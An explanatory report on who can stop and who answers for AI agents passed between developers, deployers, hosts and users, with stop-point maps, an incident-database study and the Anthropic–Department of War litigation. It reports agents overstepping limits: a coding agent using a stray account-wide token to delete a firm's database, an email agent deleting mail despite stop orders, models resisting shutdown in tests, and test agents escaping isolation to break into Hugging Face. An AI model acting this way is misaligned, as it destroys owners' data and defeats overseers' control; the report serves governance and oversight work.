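# Who controls an AI agent, and who answers for it, after it is handed to others

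## What is handed over, and to whom

An AI agent is an AI model connected to a program that lets it act through tools, accounts and other software. A chatbot can explain how to claim back the costs of a business trip, while an agent with access to the company's expense software can file the claim. Agents also write and run code, manage files and make purchases, often over many steps and with little supervision.

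Few agents stay with one company. One firm trains the model, another builds a product on it, a third deploys the product, and the accounts it works on may belong to someone else. A handoff is any step by which a model, an agent or access to accounts passes to another party. The chain of custody is the record of who held which part of the agent, with what powers, and when. Governments have begun to treat unclear responsibility for agents as a security problem. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), named "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents when it announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

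### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. In the guide's expense-claim example, the model reads the receipts and plans the steps. The harness supplies the model's instructions and limits, such as a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The tools are services the model can use, such as email, a calendar or the expense software. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can access there, so the same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

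*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a technology report from the United Nations University, uses "harness" more broadly to mean all the software between the model's output and the outside world. This includes the parts that store the agent's memory and let it resume after an interruption. A plainer name for all of this software is "the program".

Servers and credentials also matter once an agent is handed over. Servers are the computers that run the model and the program, and the model often runs on one company's servers and the program on another's. Credentials are the passwords, API keys and access tokens that let an agent use an account or service.

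A language model only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's documentation for software developers, sets out how that output leads to an action:

1. The program sends the model the user's task and a list of available tools, with the form that each tool's input must take.
2. The model returns a structured request, which gives the name of a tool and the values to run it with.
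3. The program runs the tool, for instance by querying a database or writing a file.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns something other than a tool request, usually a final answer.

In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues that an AI agent can be controlled through the program that carries out its model's requests. When a model is told to send an email, it produces a request, and the program that holds the account determines whether the email is sent. Output that resists a shutdown also has no effect until a program executes it. Because that program is conventional software, cancelling a credential (revocation), closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it, whatever the model produces.

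That reasoning assumes that someone can reach the program and its permissions, but control of these may be split between companies, even for one agent working on one task. Anthropic says that most tools run in the customer's own code, but that its servers run some, including web search and code execution. A customer can inspect and refuse each request to a tool it runs itself. It enables a server-run tool in advance and usually learns what ran only afterwards, when several searches may already have taken place.

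The settings of those gates are handed over with the program rather than with the model. Liu lists permission rules, approval steps where a person must confirm, lists of allowed and forbidden actions, and the choice of a sealed-off space to run the agent in. An organisation that takes over a familiar model inside an unfamiliar program has in practice accepted a different agent. Liu cites WildClawBench, a set of tests that keeps the tasks and files constant while changing the surrounding program, and reports that the same task can then turn out differently. Good test results for the model alone are therefore weak evidence about an agent built on it.

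### The parties

The usual names for the parties owe much to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The developer trains the model, which broadly determines what the agent can do. The deployer builds and operates the larger system, including the model's standing instructions, its links to tools and the user interface. The user starts an instance of the agent and gives it its goals.

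A company can hold several of these roles or share one with other companies. In the white paper's example, a scheduling assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI was the developer because it trained the model. It also ran the model and connected it to tools, while a second firm designed the interface, wrote the instructions and supplied the template for invitations, so the two shared the role of deployer. If the second firm had trained the model further on its own data, it would also have been a developer. The customer who asked for a meeting was the user. An organisation that buys a finished agent and puts it to work is also a deployer, and often the user too. The EU's AI Act adds the term "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

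Three more parties complete the chain. A cloud host owns the servers that run the model or the program, or that store the data an agent works on. A marketplace lists agents and add-ons and passes them on to customers. It affects who gets access and on what commercial terms, but in Liu's analysis it does not by itself determine how a model's output becomes an action. The last party is the outsider who may be harmed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this party the recipient, a person or organisation that experiences the agent's action without any part in producing it.

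Each party in the chain has only part of the relevant knowledge. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their model's weaknesses but not how others will use it. Deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of a fault that someone upstream has already found. Commercial secrecy explains part of this lack of shared knowledge. In other cases, no one upstream knows of the risk, because it arises only when one company's component is combined with another's.

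### Four things called control

To say that a company "controls" its agent can mean any of four things:

- Capacity to stop is the technical ability to halt the agent or a part of it.
- Authority to stop is the legal or contractual right to halt it, or to order someone else to halt it.
- Oversight is being able to see what the agent does and to intervene.
- Responsibility is the duty to answer for what the agent has done, which may include paying for the harm.

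Someone who runs a small agent on a personal laptop may have all four. When an agent runs across several organisations, they are split among different parties. According to Perez, the party with legal authority may lack the technical means, the party best placed to notice the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from the agent may have little incentive to interrupt it. The developer, the deployer and the server operator can each stop part of such a system, but according to Perez none can stop all of it.

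A person may also be able to direct an agent without having the authority to do so. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and then gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him.

An accident in April 2026 shows how the four can separate in ordinary business. PocketOS sells software to car rental companies. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had wiped out the firm's database and backups in nine seconds. The database was hosted by Railway, a cloud company. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working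 on an unrelated problem when it found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion command. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the command, as it would have for an engineer's script. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to the whole account. The deletion took effect immediately through the channel the agent used, whereas Railway's website would have delayed it for 48 hours.

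PocketOS had the authority to stop the agent because it had put the agent to work. It also had the capacity, since it could have closed the program or cancelled the token, but the deletion took nine seconds, too little time to do either. Railway had the capacity to delay the deletion, as its website already did for deletions made there, but its system treated the agent's request like any other. The car rental companies, whose data was deleted along with PocketOS's, had no way to stop it. Railway later recovered the data, saying the backups had only looked unavailable, and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, read Railway's post as an apparent admission of some culpability. Abdelwahab also points to the breadth of the token and the agent's misreading of its task.

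OpenAI's white paper had already described this kind of dispute, using an invented case. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any action, the user could have withheld the ability to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues write that "every party can arguably cast blame on the other", and a party may be held responsible for something it could not reasonably have prevented.

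Their remedy is baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, so that people can ask who fell short after an accident. They also want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They leave open how to divide that accountability and expect the answer to vary. More of it may fall on the doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital, but on the app's maker if the same tool is sold to consumers as an app. OpenAI was itself a developer and a deployer, so it had an interest in how accountability was divided.

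Later writers disagree about how far the party closest to the action should answer for it. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues from the loop between model and program that because the program need not accept what the model returns, responsibility for acting on a bad reply lies on the program's side, and ultimately with the agent's owner. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm that uses an agent primarily responsible, but they object to placing the whole burden on any one party, which would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. The two accounts differ on whether the power to refuse an output is enough to make a party responsible, or whether the party must also have had the information to judge that output. In the PocketOS case, Burgess's rule also assigns responsibility to more than one party,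 since it covers both the firm that set the agent to work and Railway, whose system accepted the deletion command.

### Mandate and ownership

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate from its ownership. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on behalf of a person or organisation, the principal, who can revoke it. Ownership is operational, meaning that the owner keeps the agent running, directly or through an operator, and can suspend it or shut it down.

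One party can operate an agent while another holds its mandate, as when a vendor runs an agent that orders stock for a shop. If the shop revokes the mandate, the agent loses its right to place orders, but the program still runs on the vendor's servers and may still be able to order if it has the shop's credentials. If the vendor shuts the agent down, the ordering stops, whether or not the shop wanted that, but suppliers still have the orders already sent. Someone ending the arrangement therefore has to deal with the mandate, the running program and the credentials separately.

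In Dias Ferreira's scheme, the principal answers for the agent's behaviour while a mandate is in force, and the current owner is responsible when no one holds a mandate. Every agent should have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down. A shop that speaks of "our agent" is usually the principal in these terms, and the vendor is the owner. The scheme is a theoretical proposal, not a statement of any country's law. One weakness is that, in the vendor's case, the shop would answer for behaviour that the vendor's program and the developer's training largely shaped.

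Longer chains add a fourth role, the delegator, who assigns a particular task. When one agent passes part of its work to another, the delegator may not be the principal for whom the work is ultimately done.

### Four routes of handoff

Agents and their parts change hands in four main ways. The model or program can be installed on servers that the customer runs. A developer can openly release a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it as an open-weight model. An intermediary can list an agent or add-on in a marketplace and distribute it to customers whom its maker may never meet. A person or firm can also lend credentials, which gives access to their accounts and need not involve moving the agent.

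The routes often combine. A firm can download an open-weight model, build an agent on it and list the agent in a marketplace, where a buyer installs it and connects it to company email. An agent can also get access that nobody deliberately gave it, as happened at PocketOS, where the token was on a machine the agent could search.

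## How to find out who can stop an agent

An agent that has been handed to others can rarely be stopped with a single control. Anyone who hands over or accepts an agent needs to know who can stop each part, who has the right to do so, and what will keep running anyway.

### Telling an agent to stop and ending its program

Ending the program that runs an agent stops it whatever the model replies. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, because that message goes to the model like any other instruction and what happens next depends on the model's reply.

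This difference mattered in an accident in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but once she connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

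According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue posted screenshots of the instant messages in which she ordered the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to her Mac mini. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, also describes repeated failed attempts to stop the agent remotely before she intervened physically.

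Yue had every right to stop the agent, but she could do so only at the computer itself. The weeks on the test inbox gave her evidence of how well the agent sorted email, but not of whether she could stop it from another room. Cancelling its access through the email provider might have worked from a phone, if she knew where to find the setting.

Perez argues that even a firmly worded instruction is only one of the factors that influence what a model does. Models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, sometimes despite explicit instructions to allow it. A dependable way to stop an agent therefore has to use controls that the agent cannot alter or bypass.

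A stop button that only sends the model a message is no stronger than typing the message. If the button ends the program, its effect depends on what happens to work in progress. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user takes direct control of the task. They point out that an interrupted system might abort at once or finish its current step, and that someone may then have to reverse part of the work. For example, an agent that aborts while moving a set of files can leave them split between two folders, and an agent that finishes its current step may delete another hundred emails before it stops.

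### The six stop points

A stop point is a place in a running agent where someone can halt it. Perez lists six, and their numbering is not an order for shutting them down.

1. The model. Its developer usually controls this point and can prevent the model from producing new output. The program may still carry out requests that the model has already returned.
2. The tool interfaces, which connect the program to email, payment systems and other services. The deployer usually controls them. Cutting one off ends the agent's use of that connection, but the program may retry, switch to another tool or find another route to the same result.
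3. The program's server. The deployer or the cloud company can shut it down, which ends that copy of the program. Someone can start the program again elsewhere, and the model remains available to everyone else who uses it.
4. The model's servers. The company that provides the model usually controls these too. If they stop answering, the program receives no new requests to carry out, but it keeps running, and tool calls that it has already issued can still take effect.
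5. The compute hardware, meaning the specialised processors beneath the model's servers. Perez names the chip maker or a regulator as the usual controller. Withholding processors can prevent a model from running, but today's export controls govern who acquires chips, not what the chips do afterwards. Some researchers propose processors that would stop working unless someone periodically renewed their authorisation.
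6. The power supply. The utility or the data centre can cut it, which stops the local machines. A sudden cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it changes nothing outside those machines.

The first and fourth points are hard to tell apart when a developer runs its own model. They are distinct when another company hosts the model, because the host controls the servers and the developer may have no switch to use. The last two points are crude in a shared data centre, where cutting the power would also halt unrelated customers' work. On a personal computer, they can be the quickest way to stop an agent. Yue could have ended the program or pulled the plug, but had to reach the same machine to do either.

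Several parties may also control the same stop point. A deployer can disconnect its program from a mailbox, the mailbox's owner can cancel the credential, and the email company can suspend the account. If the deployer only disconnects the running program, a restarted copy may connect again with the same credential. Canceling the credential prevents that, unless the agent has another one for the same account. Perez notes that a lasting halt can depend on permissions that different parties hold, so that no single party can bring it about even though the parties together could.

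The list is not exhaustive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents communicated during a test through a shared store of software components, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Perez treats that channel as another place where someone could have intervened. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's defences stopped the intrusion before the company knew whose agents they were. An organisation can therefore sometimes block an agent's actions in its own systems, even if it does not control the agent.

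### What no halt undoes

Stopping an agent affects only what it does next. A message it has already sent is in the recipient's mailbox, an order is in the seller's database, and a payment is in the records of two banks. None of the six stop points can change those records. Shutting down the program also does not restore a customer record it has already changed in the deployer's own systems.

Pending work is easier to overlook. An email scheduled for Monday or an order waiting in a queue may go ahead even after the agent is stopped, unless someone finds and cancels it.

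Reversing a completed action takes a new action, usually by whoever holds the record. A seller may refund a purchase, unless its terms rule that out. A second email can correct a mistaken one, but the recipient has already read the first. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent doesn't reverse the trades, and unwinding them is slow, costly and incomplete.

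The better protection is to make some actions reversible before the agent starts. Perez proposes a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, during which an authorised person can step in. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, and a storage company could keep deleted data recoverable. Railway's delay on deletions works this way. Perez would require a delay only where the potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. Perez also recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent cannot access them.

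### Four questions to ask

Knowing the stop points does not settle who will use them, or when. Perez asks four questions of any arrangement for stopping a machine:

- What can be stopped, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop?

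The first two questions concern the capacity and the authority to stop. The other two concern the decision to stop, which can fail even when someone has both. All four are easy to answer for an escalator. It has a red button, anyone present may press it in an emergency, the danger is visible, and recognising it takes no expertise. Yet in February 2026, at Davis station near Boston, riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

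An agent's failures are often less visible than that. Perez describes agents that drift from their task in small steps that each look sensible. No single step seems to justify a stop, so the evidence has to be a pattern, such as a third purchase for the same trip. Perez cites a study in which a monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. People can set the threshold for a stop in advance, so they don't have to argue about it during an accident.

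Knowledge of the danger and the records of it are also scattered along the chain. Effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the facts, the authority to act and procedures to follow, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts. A supervisor may see only the final output when the mistake happened earlier, in a tool call, and another company may control the logs that would reveal it. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest checking whether the person with the stop control can read the relevant logs without first asking another company.

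Contracts and internal rules have to supply most of the answers, since Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments. The following procedure turns the stop points and the questions into a map for one particular agent:

1. List the stop points and write down who controls each one. Include every credential, with the name of whoever can cancel it.
2. For each point, record the exact action that causes a halt and where someone has to be to take it. "The vendor can turn it off" is not enough. The entry should name a button, a command or a telephone number that someone answers at night.
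3. Find the contract term, internal rule or law that gives that person the right to act, and note who could object.
4. Agree on the evidence that justifies a halt. Check who would see it first and how that person would reach someone with a stop control.
5. Compare the time from first sign to halt with the time the agent needs to do serious harm. At PocketOS, no human response would have been fast enough.
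6. List what would remain after each halt, including scheduled tasks, and who could cancel or reverse it.
7. Try the halts while the agent is doing something harmless, from the place and device that people would really use. Repeat the trial when the program, its host or its credentials change.

The fifth step can show that no stop, however fast, will work in time. The remedy is then to limit what the agent can do by removing a tool, capping its spending or requiring approval.

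### A worked example

Suppose user E finds a travel-booking agent in marketplace D. Deployer B wrote the agent's program, which runs on cloud company C's servers. The program sends requests to a model that developer A trained and runs on its own servers. E gives the agent a payment card and access to a mailbox, and asks for one return flight to Lisbon.

B's program counts a booking as complete only when the airline's confirmation appears in the inbox. One Saturday night, the confirmation goes to the spam folder, so the agent buys the ticket again every four minutes and emails E's hosts a new arrival time after each purchase. The contract terms and times below are invented, but a real map would have the same columns.

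| Where to halt it | Who can stop it | Who may | Who would notice | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | A | A, if its terms with B allow it | Probably nobody at A, because each request resembles an ordinary booking | Seconds once A acts, but reaching A may take days | The program and any purchase already under way |
| The flight-booking tool | B | B | B, if it monitors repeat purchases | Seconds if staff are on duty, otherwise Monday | The program, which may try another booking site |
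| The program's server | B or C | B; C only on grounds in its contract with B | B, from its logs; C sees a server working normally | Minutes for B, hours or longer for C | Tickets and sent emails; a restart brings the agent back |
| E's card | E or the bank | E; the bank under the card's terms | E, from payment alerts | Two minutes, from a phone | Earlier payments; the agent keeps trying to buy |
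| E's mailbox | E or the email company | E; the email company under its terms | E, from the sent folder | Five minutes, from the account settings | Emails already sent; purchases continue |
| The marketplace listing | D | D, under its own rules | D, after complaints | Days | Copies already in use, including E's |
| Hardware and power | A and C, or their data centres | The same companies, within their contracts | Nobody | Impractical, because other customers would lose service | Tickets and sent emails |

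E would notice first but controls only the card and the mailbox. A could cut off the model's answers within seconds but has no reason to suspect anything. B has the most useful controls, including the power to end the program, but may have nobody on duty. Removing the agent from the marketplace would protect future customers but would not help E that night.

The order of the halts also matters. Blocking the card first stops the losses. E might start with the mailbox instead, because the agent is writing to people in E's name, but then the program could not find a confirmation and would go on buying tickets. Once the card is blocked, E can cancel the mailbox credential, and B can save the logs, end the program and make sure that it does not restart. After that, someone still has to ask the airline to cancel the extra tickets and tell the hosts which arrival time is right.

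Perez cites a precedent from chemical plants, where operators shut equipment down in a set sequence because an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release they are trying to prevent. An agent's handover papers could include a similar sequence for stopping the agent.

The map also shows easy changes that B and E could make before the trip without changing A's model. B could require approval for a second purchase, give E a button that ends the program, and publish a telephone number for weekends. E could use a card with a low spending limit.

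### What the makers disclose

A buyer would want to fill in much of such a map before accepting an agent, but the public documentation is uneven. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what was publicly known about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025, based on documentation, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with the developers.

Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n had none, although they can act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company with forty agents may hesitate to stop them all when only one is misbehaving. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene while a task was running.

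Information about what the agents were doing was patchy too. Ten agents provided detailed records of their actions, and six more showed only summaries of their reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer could monitor an individual run.

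The Index also has eight fields per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Two-thirds of the agents had a documented stop, so Perez's summary of the Index, that most developers disclose "almost nothing about oversight or stop features", is too strong. Developers disclose less about testing, including whether anyone outside the company has checked the agent.

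These figures cover only what developers disclosed. Staufer and colleagues did not test the stop controls, so a documented control might not work, and a product might have one that isn't documented. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on their entries, and products have changed since. A buyer can ask the vendor about a missing entry and test any stop control that is documented.

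Even a cooperative vendor may not know everything about who can stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's Breeze as a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, so each would have to supply part of the information.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied past cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had fixed beforehand. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, halted the system, and whether a halt would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by a set procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

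In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez does not count a later apology, software fix or lawsuit as a stop, or a withdrawal after the harm was complete. The distinction is not always easy to follow. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one ran into a child.

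Of the 241 stops, 209 came from regulators, courts, companies withdrawing their products, or platforms and cloud providers cutting off service. The other 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system.

The coding found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require a halt, or the technical means did not exist. The balance depended heavily on the type of harm:

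| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The finding that most harmful systems kept running without being stopped is fairly robust within this database. The share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and it rises to about 86% if the contested cases are coded the other way. These figures don't estimate the share for AI failures in general, because the database contains reported incidents, and faults caught quickly and quietly are less likely to appear there.

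The split between missing authority and missing technology is less reliable. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models gave the same answer on feasibility in only 60% of incidents. One coding rule also classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing legal authority. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 incidents in the authority column. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content would move many of them to the technology column. Perez also re-examined 24 cases where the models' answers matched, chosen mainly because they were difficult or high-stakes, and changed five.

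The pattern reverses for agents. Perez classified 120 incidents as involving agentic systems, meaning systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Someone or something stopped 32% of these, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means were missing. Perez had not planned this breakdown in advance, and the classification by autonomy was among the least reliable in the study. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. This is weak evidence about an agent that books flights or sorts email, though the PocketOS and inbox accidents fit the same pattern.

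## When the customer runs the model on its own systems

The model behind an agent can run on its developer's servers, on a cloud company's servers, or inside an isolated network that the customer controls. In the travel-booking example, developer A ran the model on its own servers and could have cut off the model's answers within seconds. If the customer had run its own copy on an isolated network, A could not have cut them off.

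In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) litigated in two federal courts over a model the Department ran on its own systems. The filings and rulings describe in unusual detail what a developer can still do after it hands a model over.

### Three ways to host a model

Whoever runs the servers has most of the technical ability to control the agent. Contracts can limit how that party uses that ability, for instance by requiring notice before a suspension or restricting who may read a customer's prompts. The table shows the usual arrangement.

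| Power | Developer serves the model | Cloud company serves it | Customer's isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend it | Developer | Cloud company; the developer may have to ask it to act | Customer, or the contractor running it |
| Read its logs | Developer, within its privacy terms | Cloud company; the developer only if the arrangement gives it access | Customer; the developer sees only what the customer sends |
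| Update it | Developer | Developer supplies a new version and the cloud company installs it | Developer supplies a new version and the customer decides whether to install it |
| Retire it | Developer | Cloud company, sometimes because the developer withdraws the version | Customer; the copy works until someone removes it |

Anthropic's models illustrate the first and last columns. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, has a monitor that only records risk scores for prompts and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see those scores. Its role on the Department's systems is limited to providing the model to the Department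 or its main contractor.

When a customer gets a model through a cloud company or other partner, even a small change can involve the customer, the partner and the developer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to fix the problem.

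Anthropic cannot patch an installed Claude model the way ordinary software is patched; it has to train a replacement. The Department and outside cloud providers test each new model with prompts that imitate real work, and the Department decides when to deploy it. Until then the old copy stays unchanged, like a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

The customer can stop its own agent under all three arrangements, which differ in who else can stop it. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can withdraw the model from its own servers, but it can only warn a customer who holds an isolated copy.

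### The contract and the ultimatum

The Department began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model. While these limits were in force, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

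That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform, and the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

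Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it, a contradiction that the California court later held against the government.

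Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

He made the formal designation under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment and was leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

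The Department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Department systems within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts. The California court dates this order to 5 March, while Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the other case, dates it to 6 March, so the deadline fell on 1 or 2 September.

### Two claims about control

Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the appeals court's opinion, he cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Guardrails are limits on what a system will do.

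Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the software company Palantir and the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

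Anthropic contradicted the technical claim in its brief of 22 April. It said that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log in to a Department system to change or disable a running model. The company could influence the Department's models only before deployment.

| Question | The Department | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company shut down or alter a running copy? | Yes, according to Michael's memorandum and his declaration of 17 March | No |
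| Can its engineers affect a copy after delivery? | Yes; Michael pointed to engineers with security clearance | Only if the Department gives them access, under its supervision |
| Can it shape the next version? | Yes, perhaps without telling the Department | Yes, but the Department tests each version before using it |

The Department soon weakened its position on the first question. On 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his declaration discussed only the risk from model updates, and the Department eventually told the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

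Anthropic's technical account came from its own executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Department ran the systems and was auditing them for malicious changes, so it was well placed to produce contrary evidence. The California court noted that the Department offered none. This is good evidence that Anthropic had no remote switch on these systems, though it doesn't show how other developers' models are installed elsewhere.

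By then, the two sides were arguing about different points in time. Anthropic was right that it could not reach a copy once it was installed, but it still determined what the next version would be like, as the Department correctly argued.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. The statute in that case, section 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this language covers covert acts and hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

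She also considered the risk from updates. The Department tests every new model and decides when to deploy it, and produced no evidence that its tests would miss a weakness introduced by Anthropic. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before punishing it. She set aside the section 3252 designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

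On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2 to 1 for the Department on the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act's definition ends with "otherwise manipulate", where section 3252 has "otherwise subvert". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read this definition to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. They required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

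Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the argument about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The Department could escape that influence by keeping an old copy, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, a developer with no connection to the customer's network still has control, because the customer will eventually need another model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

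The majority was right that a customer who needs current models depends on whoever trains them, but it is hard to see how the disputed contract term would have changed this. The two prohibitions were promises about use, and breaking them would not shut a model down. If Anthropic had agreed to "all lawful uses", it would still have trained the next version. The Department argued in California that the company could secretly alter a model regardless of the contract, yet it also said that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted the term. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A defender of the ruling could reply that a developer that openly objects to certain uses is more likely to train a refusal into its next model. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about the company's conduct and doesn't follow from the technology.

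Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in a list with terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." In her view, Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

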